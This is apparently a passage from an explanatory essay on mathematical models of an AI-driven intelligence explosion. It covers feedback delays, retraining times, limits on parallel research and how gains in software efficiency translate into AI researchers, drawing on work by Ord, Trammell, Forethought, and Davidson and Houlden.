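In the basic model, a gain in software efficiency enlarges the AI workforce as soon as researchers find it. In practice, a developer must first build the gain into a new or modified AI system and deploy it. Ord calls the time one full loop takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. This time can be seconds when an AI system rewrites the code that organises its own work, but designing better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

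Above the self-acceleration threshold, the basic model predicts that software efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date, but only if the feedback loop has no delay or the delay shrinks to zero. In other feedback loops, a short delay often makes no practical difference. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes the rise well enough.

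### Superexponential and singular growth

Growth is superexponential if its proportional rate keeps rising without limit, and singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date. With constant exponents and instant feedback, r > 1 produces both, so it is easy to treat them as the same thing. Ord separates them by letting the speed of progress be any positive function of software efficiency, dA/dt = f(A). At that speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity:

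t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this sum, the blow-up integral, is finite. In the basic model, f(A) is c × A^(1+m), where m is λ − β. If m is positive, the integral equals 1/(m × g₀), the blow-up date found earlier. If m is 0, the integral is infinite, and growth is exponential and does not reach infinity in finite time.

The equation dA/dt = A log A lies between these cases. Its growth rate is log A, which rises with every doubling, so growth is superexponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases without limit, though extremely slowly, so growth isn't singular. The number of doublings grows exponentially but remains finite at any given time. For example, if software starts with one doubling behind it and that number doubles every year, there are 1,024 doublings after ten years and about a million after twenty.

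Ord thinks AI research could follow this equation if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. He found that Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the technological singularity, had already preferred it because Kurzweil couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But with instant feedback, f(A) has to fall in a very narrow range, above A but below every higher power of A. If ideas were even slightly harder to find, A log A would no longer be superexponential.

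The blow-up integral depends on f(A) at every level of A up to infinity. Measurements over a limited range can show that progress is accelerating, but they can't show that it would become infinite in finite time without an assumption about the rest of the curve.

### Turns of fixed length

Delays make the middle case ordinary. Suppose that a developer releases a new AI system every three months and runs only the latest one. Only finitely many releases happen before any date, and each adds a finite gain, so software efficiency stays finite no matter how the gains grow. If each turn of the loop adds A², for instance, A grows doubly exponentially, whereas with instant feedback the same rule would take A to infinity in finite time. In Ord's more extreme example, each turn adds e^A, and after n turns A is still finite, though it is a tower of exponentials n levels high.

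Jones's law can take the same form. Let T be the generation time, and let the workforce stay constant until the next release. Adding up the research done in one turn gives

(A_new / A_old)^β = 1 + β × c × T × A_old^(λ−β)

The right side rises with A_old exactly when λ > β. Each release then brings a larger percentage gain than the last. The delay therefore removes the infinity but leaves the threshold for acceleration at r = 1 for any T.

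The earlier example with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6 shows the size of the effect. With instant feedback, the first doubling takes six months and the model reaches infinity after 32 months. The right-hand column shows the case with the same initial growth rate but a workforce that is updated only every three months.

| Time since full automation | Gain with instant feedback | Gain with three-month turns |
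|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.8-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 26-fold |
| 30 months | 11,000-fold | 110-fold |
| 36 months | Infinite after 32 months | 970-fold |
| 48 months | | 27 million-fold |

The delay has little effect in the first year but a great effect near the date when the model without a delay reaches infinity. It still postpones the large gains by only about a year.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a continuous model in which feedback arrives after a fixed delay D. They find that any such delay prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time and that, when r is above 1, log(log A) eventually grows at the rate log r / D. The total number of doublings then grows by a factor of about r in each period of length D. In the three-month example, this total grows by 34% in the first turn of the fifth year and by 44% in the last,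 and its growth per turn is approaching 50%. The eventual pace with a fixed delay is determined by the ratio λ/β, whereas the difference λ − β determines how sharply progress accelerates when feedback is instant.

### When generation times shrink

Infinity becomes possible again if each turn is shorter than the last. Ord's Singularity Theorem says that growth in discrete turns is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

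- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains add up without bound. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition. The gain per turn may even shrink, as long as the total passes every limit.

In an example from Solomonoff's work, AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and each doubling halves the next generation time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, so speed grows without bound in that time and growth is singular.

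Now suppose that the first turn again takes two years but the nth turn takes 1/n as long as the first, so the turns last 24 months, 12, 8, 6 and so on. They still shrink towards zero, but too slowly for infinitely many to be complete by any date. The third and fourth turns together take 14 months, the next four take 15 and the next eight take 16, and each further doubling of the number of turns adds at least 14 months. A thousand turns take 15 years and a million take almost 29. If each turn doubles software efficiency, the result is the same doubly exponential growth as in the equation with A log A.

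Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares a loop whose nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A with one whose nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop is singular, despite its much smaller gains. But if both start at A = 1 and the first turn takes a month, the second loop takes about 101 months to reach infinity, and a month before that A is still only about 460. In the first loop, A passes 10^600 in the third month. Whether growth is singular can therefore be a very poor guide to how fast A grows at levels that matter.

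A falling doubling time also doesn't show that growth will become infinite by some finite date. In the example with three-month turns, software doubles about every 11 days early in the fifth year, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero although the generation time never changes. Rising growth rates can mislead in the same way. Ord points out that if some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date. Readers of the economic models might nevertheless take those three months as a sign of an approaching infinity.

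He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research, and the others probably each need some minimum time. If generation times fell to that minimum and each turn brought the same percentage gain, growth would speed up from a human pace to a machine pace, then continue as a very fast exponential until software neared its ceiling. In the equation for fixed turns, a constant percentage gain corresponds to r = 1. If r were still above 1 when generation times reached their minimum, the percentage gain per turn would keep growing and progress would keep accelerating.

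Ord doesn't think the process is safe just because growth stays finite. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

### Training a new model from scratch

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* attributes the delay in the software loop to training new models. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and that direct evidence is lacking on how much this would slow progress.

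The research group Forethought tried to estimate the effect from theory in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note with tentative conclusions. The note starts with a field above the threshold in which software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the basic model this number is 1/m, so five corresponds to an m of 0.2.

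The analysis then adds retraining as a separate step. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, research and training must each take half as long, and faster research doesn't by itself shorten a training run. When training efficiency doubles, a developer would normally train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. It could instead train an equally capable model with half the computation, which takes half as long on the same chips. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, because the developer uses one of the six to shorten training.

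In general, retraining adds one to the number of doublings needed. In terms of the acceleration exponent,

m with retraining = m / (1 + m)

Retraining lowers m but leaves a positive m positive, so it slows the acceleration without moving the threshold. The effect is largest where acceleration would have been fastest. An m of 0.2 falls only to 0.17, which makes acceleration take about 20% longer. An m of 1 falls to 0.5, so the pace doubles after two doublings of software instead of one. With the averages Chan and colleagues use, m falls from 0.39 to 0.28, and the time until progress is ten times as fast rises from 17 months to about 23. By then, a training run that once took three months would have to take nine days.

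That last figure shows how much the analysis assumes. Generation times shrink as fast as the pace rises, which satisfies the Zeno condition, so the model still reaches infinity. A pace a hundred times as fast requires training runs of less than a day, and a thousandfold speed-up requires runs of about two hours. Ord's expectation of a floor seems more plausible than runs that shrink indefinitely. Forethought also assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips at once, and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. The analysis is too pessimistic in assuming that research and training alternate, because researchers can keep improving software while a model trains.

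### A sudden start

Forethought's spreadsheet models give a much longer delay. They begin just after a 100-day training run has produced an AI system that can do all AI research, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as it was at the time of Forethought's analysis. Half of the computing power used for that run then goes to finding better algorithms, and the other half keeps training the system. The comparison version puts all of that computing power into research and applies each improvement immediately.

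In the retraining version, better algorithms improve the system little at first because it has already had 100 days of training. After 60 days, each unit of training computation is four times as effective as at the start, but the system's total effective training has grown by only about 60%. The table gives the time until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model, including for a variant with an initial training run of 30 days.

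| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in the spreadsheets, compared with 20% longer in the theoretical analysis. The results differ because research in the spreadsheets suddenly runs ten times as fast while training runs are still as long as before, whereas in the theoretical analysis developers have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up.

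The size of the delay therefore depends on whether full automation arrives suddenly. AI's share of research work has been rising gradually, which suggests a smaller delay. But a gradual rise reduces the delay only if developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, and competition gives them a reason to train more capable models instead. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins, but that this is much more plausible if training runs have fallen to a month or less.

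Davidson and Houlden added the rule of one extra doubling to their simulation and found almost no change. The share of simulation runs that compress ten years of progress into one was 19% with retraining and 17% without. This is only weakly reassuring because, with their middle values, software has to double about 20 times before the pace doubles even without retraining, so one more doubling makes little difference. Their version also makes slowdowns gentler, because a developer whose progress is slowing can let its training runs get longer again. And because it uses the same rule as Forethought's theoretical analysis, it also assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter.

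### Improving a model after training

Some improvements don't require training a new model from scratch and can take effect quickly. Developers can give an existing model better instructions and tools, train it further on selected tasks, or store its internal numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power to run.

Forethought leaves these improvements out of its calculations but thinks that large ones could allow a very fast explosion without retraining. Davidson and Houlden suggest that returns may diminish steeply while the underlying model stays the same, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this approach can go. Ord thinks that an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns the code around itself, for example, might make some progress but is very unlikely to take off while the model inside doesn't change.

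If these doubts are right, progress could come in bursts. A new model would let the quick loop produce a series of improvements, which would tail off until the next model finished training. The length of training runs would still limit progress over several generations. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training from scratch and for the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that follows it.

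## Parallel research and faster thinking

The effect of the duplication exponent λ on the threshold depends on whether one starts from an estimate of β or of r, so it is easy to misjudge.

### When a lower λ changes the answer

If β is already known, a lower λ means a lower r. With β at 0.6, r is 1.5 if λ is 0.9 but only 0.83 if λ is 0.5, so heavier duplication alone can move the field from above the threshold to below it.

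But researchers more often estimate r directly, from the past growth of software efficiency and research effort. Any duplication has already slowed the software growth in that record, so the estimate includes λ. β must then equal λ/r, which gives

λ − β = λ × (1 − 1/r)

The bracket is positive whenever r is above 1. A lower λ shrinks the acceleration exponent but can't change its sign. At r = 1.2, the bracket is one sixth. The model reaches infinity after a time of 1/((λ − β) × g₀), so halving λ with r held at 1.2 doubles that time. The table uses 4.5 months as the time software efficiency takes to double the first time.

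| λ | β implied by r = 1.2 | λ − β | Time until efficiency becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 39 months |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 78 months |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 130 months |

A measured r already includes the effect of duplication. Multiplying an r of 1.2 by a λ of 0.6 to get 0.72 would therefore count duplication twice.

However, if AI researchers duplicate each other's work more or less than the people in the historical record did, the measured r has to be multiplied by the ratio of the AI researchers' λ to the human λ. If r was 1.2 for people with a λ of 0.6, it would be exactly 1, the threshold, for AI researchers with a λ of 0.5.

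In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) gives reasons for expecting a difference in either direction. Like Eth and Davidson, he points out that copies of an AI system can easily share what they know, but he adds that they also share biases. For example, he suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have. He thinks this lack of variety severely limits AI teams today, but that developers should eventually be able to make them more varied than human teams.

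### A guess of 0.6

Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 in their simulation and say that they are "not aware of good evidence" about its value. Chan and colleagues use averages that put λ at 1.40, more than twice as high. Davidson and Houlden halve their 0.6 because they attribute only half of software progress to research labour. This gives them a value of 0.3, which they call p, so doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by about 23%.

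In their model, p takes the place of λ in the formula above. Their middle values are an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of about 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, software efficiency would become infinite after about 5 months with p at 0.6, 11 months with p at 0.3, and 22 months with p at 0.15. (In the simulation r falls, so this never happens.)

Each run of the simulation draws r and p separately. Davidson and Houlden draw r rather than β because their best evidence is about r, though they consider the objection that β is more fundamental. If that evidence points to an r of 2 and a run draws a high p, then β must also be high, or the run would contradict the evidence. This is the right way to treat a measured r, provided that AI researchers have the same λ as people.

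The treatment of the initial speed-up is less convincing, because the simulation also draws it separately even though one of the estimates behind it depends on λ. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce that estimate from 15-fold to about 9-fold. Expecting AI researchers to get in each other's way is therefore a reason to lower both the initial speed-up and p.

### Copies and speed

λ applies to additional researchers and not to faster ones, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast still remembers what she tried that morning. In the simple model that Davidson and Houlden use for the initial speed-up, a 900-fold increase in research labour makes progress about 8 times as fast if it consists entirely of extra copies and 30 times as fast if it consists entirely of extra speed. Their figure of 15 comes from an even split.

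The same distinction changes the threshold. Let N be the number of AI researchers and v their thinking speed. On fixed chips, N × v is proportional to software efficiency A, assuming that doubling one researcher's speed takes no more computing power than running a second researcher. If nothing else limits the work, a staff that thinks twice as fast does in one month what it would otherwise do in two, so speed counts in full:

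growth rate of A = constant × v × N^λ / A^β

Suppose that a share s of each efficiency gain, measured in doublings, goes into speed and the rest into copies. Then v grows as A^s and N as A^(1−s), and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ(1−s)+s−β). Progress accelerates if

λ(1 − s) + s > β

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, adding copies alone does not meet the condition, because 0.5 is below 0.7. An even split between copies and speed gives 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which meets it, as does any s above 0.4. If β is 1 or more, no split is enough, because the left side reaches only 1 even with speed alone.

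An even split between more copies and faster thinking may be optimistic. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold increase in effective computing power might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. (Effective computing power counts better software as if it were additional chips.) Ignoring the greater capability, that is about ten doublings of copies and two of speed, so s is about one sixth. The left side of the condition is then 0.58, and the example with β = 0.7 stays below the threshold.

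Dividing the condition by β and replacing β with λ/r gives a version for a measured r:

r × (1 − s + s/λ) > 1

For a given r, a lower λ now makes acceleration more likely. It implies a lower β, which means that crowding held researchers back more than the difficulty of ideas did, and faster thinking avoids crowding. With λ = 0.5 and an even split, an r of 0.67 is enough, whereas r must still exceed 1 if λ = 1, whatever the split.

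This version of the formula applies only if r is estimated from data in which better software counts as more copies. Davidson and Houlden already convert gains in speed into an equivalent number of copies. With their λ of 0.6, doubling everyone's speed has the same effect as having about 3.2 times as many researchers. Applying the formula to their r of 1.2 would therefore count speed twice.

Faster thinking speeds up research proportionally only if researchers don't have to wait for experiments. For a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast as a person, a one-week training run feels like a 30-week wait. Past human research can't show how much such waiting would slow progress, because research staffs grew but people didn't start thinking faster.

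### Why λ can't stay constant

A λ below 1 allows for diminishing returns, but it still implies that a large enough staff can make progress arbitrarily fast. Suppose that 100 engineers take a year to double the productivity of a robot factory and that λ is 0.5. Jones's law then implies that about 280 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes, which is about 53,000 times as fast.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, uses a factory of this kind to argue that the law can't hold for very large workforces. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps can't begin until others have finished.

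His argument starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A second, identical factory doubles output, but a second copy of a research paper adds almost nothing. Adding researchers speeds up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

No feasible number of chips would let AI researchers run every possible experiment at once. Trammell considers a neural network with ten trillion internal numbers, each of which can only be 0 or 1. There are 2 to the power of ten trillion such networks, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

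He sees two practical limits on AI research. First, experiments have what he calls serial depth, because some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid overlapping plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

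Faster thinking helps with coordination, since it speeds up research without adding anyone to coordinate. It does much less about serial depth.

### A ceiling that technology can raise

Trammell adds parallelization technology to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up and coordinate their work. Examples include an accurate simulator of a production line and the agent teams Anthropic has built so that many AI agents can work on one project. Effective research input is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. Better tools raise the limit set by the technology, but finding those tools is itself a research problem.

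The effect on the threshold depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research input, the usual condition still holds. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, there is a slower explosion. In Trammell's third case, the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, so automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

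One simple way to put this into Jones's law is to let the ceiling rise by q% whenever software efficiency rises by 1%. While the ceiling limits research, effective research input grows as A^q instead of A, and the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to A^(qλ−β). Progress accelerates if

q × r > 1

The table uses the earlier example with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, so r is 1.5.

| Rise in the ceiling per 1% rise in software efficiency | Time for the next doubling |
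|---|---|
| 1% or more | 81% as long |
| 0.8% | 92% as long |
| 0.67% | Equally long |
| 0.5% | 111% as long |
| No rise | 152% as long |

The last row is the same as for a fixed human staff, because researchers above the ceiling add nothing. The ceiling has to rise faster when r is closer to 1. The threshold is about 0.33% at r = 3 and 0.83% at r = 1.2.

In Trammell's model, an explosion on fixed hardware therefore still requires an r above 1, meaning that software has improved faster than research input has grown. But it also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. The historical record may be little help in estimating that, because Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in using them. Full automation would make the research workforce far larger than any in that record.

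The ceiling's starting height also matters. Trammell expects that switching from people to AI systems could raise it considerably in one step, because AI systems may be much easier to coordinate. Suppose the ceiling starts at 1,000 times what the first AI workforce needs and then rises by 0.5% for each 1% gain in software. In the example with r = 1.5, the workforce reaches the ceiling only when software is a million times as efficient as at the start, and by then progress is 63 times as fast. Most people would call that an intelligence explosion, although q × r is only 0.75. If the ceiling limited research from the start, the same field would never accelerate.

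Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially for predicting when it would happen.

### Replies and possible tests

Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's paper when they warn that the standard models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, but they don't adjust their figures for this. Their estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within 17 months assumes that λ stays constant while the workforce grows about 370-fold. Trammell questions this kind of extrapolation.

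Better communication could raise the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden note that people coordinate through language, which is slow and imperfect, whereas copies of an AI system might exchange their internal states directly. They guess that this could bring a gain of 3 to 10 times. One online commenter on Trammell's argument suggests that direct exchange combined with continual learning would probably solve the coordination problem, leaving the number of experiments that must run one after another as the main constraint. But a one-off gain of 3 to 10 times would only delay when a workforce that keeps doubling reaches the ceiling.

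In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, reaching the ceiling would lower the total elasticity. Measurements made before then would not predict the drop.

Trammell proposes an experiment that could measure the ceiling directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT more efficient to train, and compare their progress over a fixed period. This would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. Crowding would be hard to distinguish from ideas getting harder to find, because a larger group gets further in the same time and so runs into harder problems.

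## Turning efficiency gains into AI researchers

The simplest model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles AI research input. This is true by definition if efficiency means the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run. But researchers who study software progress usually measure how much computing power it takes to train a system. Doubling training efficiency might less than double the number of AI researchers, or it might produce better researchers instead of more.

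To allow for this, replace L = kA with

L = k × A^η

The conversion exponent η (eta) is the percentage by which AI research input rises when A rises by 1%. Tadepalli calls it the efficiency elasticity. Each doubling of A multiplies research input by 2^η, which is 1.41 if η is 0.5, 2 if η is 1, and 4 if η is 2.

Putting the new expression into Jones's law gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(ηλ−β)

where c is again δ × k^λ. Growth speeds up as A rises if ηλ is larger than β. Dividing both sides by ηβ turns this into a condition on r:

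r > 1/η

If η is 0.5, r must exceed 2. If η is 2, any r above 0.5 is enough.

Chan and colleagues assume that η is 1 when they estimate that progress could become ten times as fast in 17 months. The table repeats their calculation with other values of η. λ stays at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is 1.39 in every row, and the first doubling of A always takes 4.5 months.

| η | Value that r must exceed | Time for the next doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
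|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 124% as long | Never |
| 0.72 | 1.39 | Equally long | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 76% as long | 17 months |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 47% as long | 8 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% as long | 6 months |

The record of past research is therefore consistent with either a slowdown or a very sharp acceleration, depending on a number missing from the record.

The value of η depends on what A measures. Tadepalli points out that the level of technology has no natural units, so data can determine only the combination ηλ/β, not η alone. Suppose we replace training efficiency A with B = A^η, which is proportional to the research labour that the chips supply. B grows η times as fast as A for the same research, so the returns measured on B are η × r, and their threshold is 1. For example, a training-efficiency r of 1.4 with an η of 0.5 is equivalent to a workforce r of 0.7. Anyone using a published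 r has to multiply it by η once, unless its author has already done so.

### Running costs and training costs

Inference efficiency, the efficiency of running a trained model, is the easy case. If a developer halves the computing power that an AI researcher of a given ability needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so η is 1. Ways to do this include removing unneeded parts of a trained network, training a small model to imitate a large one, sending easy tasks to a model that uses less computing power, and storing results that an AI agent would otherwise compute again.

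Training efficiency concerns the computing power needed to train a system rather than to run it. It doubles when a developer can train a system to the same ability with half the computing power. This doesn't directly determine how many copies of the finished system the chips can run. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r for AI research nevertheless use training efficiency, and that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are on the two measures.

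The main reason for using the training figure is that its data are better. The training records Tadepalli uses cover about a decade and measure computing power directly, whereas his figure for running costs comes from the prices of a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025.

The two kinds of efficiency seem to have improved at similar rates in language models, as they did in OpenAI's data on image recognition. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold improvement each year. The cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. He concludes that the two sets of measurements agree.

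The agreement is loose, however. Dividing the continuous growth rates gives an η of about 1.2, but the 90% interval for running costs is 1.5-fold to 6.75-fold a year, so η could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.9 even if the training figure were exactly right.

Running costs may also have fallen partly because computing power has grown. A developer can train a small model for much longer than would normally be worthwhile, which makes training more expensive but the finished model cheap to run for its ability. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could do much less of this. The unadjusted prices of language models are an even worse guide to efficiency gains. They fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, partly because hardware got cheaper and sellers changed their pricing.

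### Using the gain to train smaller models

Suppose a developer uses better training methods only to make the same system more cheaply. How many more copies can it run?

Training a language model takes computing power roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data. DeepMind's 2022 study of language models, often called the Chinchilla paper, found that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion as they get more computing power. If so, the computing power needed to train a model rises with the square of its size, while the computing power needed to run it rises only in proportion to its size.

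Suppose a better design reaches the old performance with a model half the size. The smaller model also needs only half the data, so training takes a quarter of the computing power. Training efficiency has doubled twice, but each copy takes half as much computing power to run, so the workforce has doubled only once. So η is 0.5, and the threshold rises to r = 2. Each halving of the computing power needed for training shrinks the model by a factor of 1.41, which lets the same chips run 41% more copies.

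(Cheaper training also frees some chips to run AI researchers. That can't continue for long, because a developer can at most move all its training chips over.)

The square-root rule applies only if the whole gain comes from making models smaller. If engineers speed up the arithmetic inside the network, training and running may both speed up by the same factor, in which case η is 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in running efficiency, which puts η between 0.5 and 1.

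It could be lower still for some improvements. A method that learns equally well from half the data, with a model of the same size, doubles training efficiency but doesn't let the same chips run any more copies. To run more, the developer would have to use the saved computing power to train a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI estimate that cutting the computing power needed to run a model tenfold in this way takes between 10 and 100 times as much computing power for training. That again corresponds to an η between 0.5 and 1.

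Training efficiency, on the other hand, leaves out methods that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. If each doubling of training efficiency came with half a doubling from these methods, an η of 0.5 would rise to 1. Chan and colleagues think a proper measure of the returns to research would include both kinds of efficiency, but nobody has yet worked out how to weigh them against each other.

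### Using the gain to train better models

A developer can instead keep using the same amount of computing power for training and get a more capable system. The number of copies may then stay the same while each copy does better research. Chan and colleagues keep η at 1 in this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

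Davidson and Houlden put the figure at about 2. They start from estimates of how much more research a better-trained system does per unit of computing power used to run it. In toy machine-learning experiments, doubling the effective computing power used in training produced about 1.2 doublings of output. In studies of human productivity, the corresponding figure was about 2.

They then add half a doubling because a system improved by better methods is no larger than the old one. Under the square-root rule, a system trained with twice the effective computing power would previously have been 41% larger and so more expensive to run. They get totals of 1.7 and 2.5 doublings and settle on 2, so each copy of the new system does as much research as four copies of the old one.

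An η of 2 seems plausible for a single doubling but leads to extreme results over many doublings. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold rise in effective computing power would bring a 100-million-fold improvement in rank, in addition to more copies and faster thinking. A programmer who goes from 1,000th best in the world to 100th best improves tenfold in rank. For a system that is already the best, a tenfold improvement is like going from the best programmer on Earth to the best across ten Earths.

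A thousand times as many copies from a millionfold gain is an η of 0.5, the same as under the square-root rule. With a λ of 0.6, thinking four times as fast is worth about ten times as many copies, which raises η to 0.67. The improvement in rank has to supply the rest:

| η over the whole millionfold gain | What the improvement in rank must be worth | What the world's best researcher must be worth |
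|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Nothing | One researcher ranked 1,000th |
| 1 | 100 times as many researchers | About 6 researchers ranked 1,000th |
| 2 | 100 million times as many researchers | 1,000 researchers ranked 1,000th |

(The last column assumes that every tenfold improvement in rank is worth the same multiple.)

The best AI researcher in the world is plausibly worth six researchers ranked 1,000th. A thousand is much less plausible, even though a group that large would duplicate a lot of work. At a λ of 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only 63 times as fast, but a team of the very best would still have to work 63 times as fast as an equally large team of people who are themselves among the top thousand. Greenblatt's figures are guesses, and different ones would change the table considerably, but they suggest an η closer to 1 than to 2 over a long explosion.

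We can't settle the question with test scores, because a score has no fixed relation to the amount of research a system can do. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both scales are valid, but a 1% rise in Elo and a 1% rise in strength are very different amounts of progress, and η would differ just as much if AI research ability were measured on scales like these. The only scale that avoids this problem is research input itself, measured by how many copies of the old system it takes to match the new one.

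### Can many mediocre researchers replace one excellent one?

Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that having more AI researchers can't make up for lower quality. If so, better AI systems add more to research input than the proportional assumption allows, and η is above 1.

A fairly modest version of this argument relies on duplication, meaning that extra copies of an AI researcher partly repeat each other's work. Suppose λ is 0.5 and doubling training efficiency lets the same number of AI researchers make progress 50% faster. To get the same speed-up from copies alone, the developer would need 2.25 times as many. The gain in quality therefore speeds up progress slightly more than doubling the workforce would, and η is about 1.17. Without duplication, 50% more copies would be enough, and η would be only 0.58.

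In general, suppose that each doubling of training efficiency doubles the pace of an unchanged number of researchers x times. Matching that with copies would take x/λ doublings of the workforce, so η equals x/λ. The condition ηλ > β then becomes

x > β

λ has dropped out. Better researchers, like faster ones, don't add to the crowd, so heavy duplication is no obstacle to an explosion that comes from quality alone. It does make η itself larger, and someone who sees a high η should check whether it reflects impressive AI systems or just a low λ.

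The stronger version of the argument is that some problems can't be solved by any number of mediocre researchers. If so, more researchers can't make up for lower quality, and a single measure of research input can't describe the workforce.

Tadepalli deals with this by dividing research into tasks. An AI system either can or can't do a given task, and only among systems that can do it does he let quality and cost replace each other. Doing a task outstandingly then counts the same as doing it adequately at a much lower cost. He admits that this is the same assumption he criticises in the standard model, but finds it easier to accept for one task than for AI research as a whole. It also has a price. An AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count in his model only as a cheaper way of choosing them, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.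 (The tasks that AI can't do at all add a separate condition.)

The easier work is to check, the better a large number of AI systems can probably substitute for more skilled ones. If a hundred mediocre systems each try to make a training program faster, a developer can time all hundred versions and keep the best. But if they each propose a research programme for the next two years, someone still has to recognise the good one, so numbers are a poor substitute for skill. AI research contains a lot of both kinds of work.

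There are also reasons to expect better training to add less than proportionally to research input:

- More effective computing power may not improve every skill. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems with answers that a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance may level off even with unlimited computing power.
- Keeping up the past rate of improvement may become more expensive. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective computing power will improve AI as much as it has in recent years. They call this arguably aggressive, because developers may have to spend a lot of computing power on producing good training data. (New designs could also make it too cautious.)
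- A better system can cost more to run. If it does twice as much research per task but needs three times the computing power, a fixed stock of chips supplies a third less research than before.

The case for an η above 1 therefore rests mainly on quality, and the case for an η below 1 on running costs and on skills that better training doesn't improve. A developer has some choice between a more capable model and more copies. If a more capable model would add little, the developer can train a smaller one and run more copies, then switch back when that changes. This makes the square-root value of 0.5 look more like a pessimistic estimate than a central one, at least for gains that a developer can use either way.

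### How Davidson and Houlden combine the two

Davidson and Houlden convert gains in both capability and speed into an equivalent number of copies. Their r therefore already includes η, and the threshold for r is 1.

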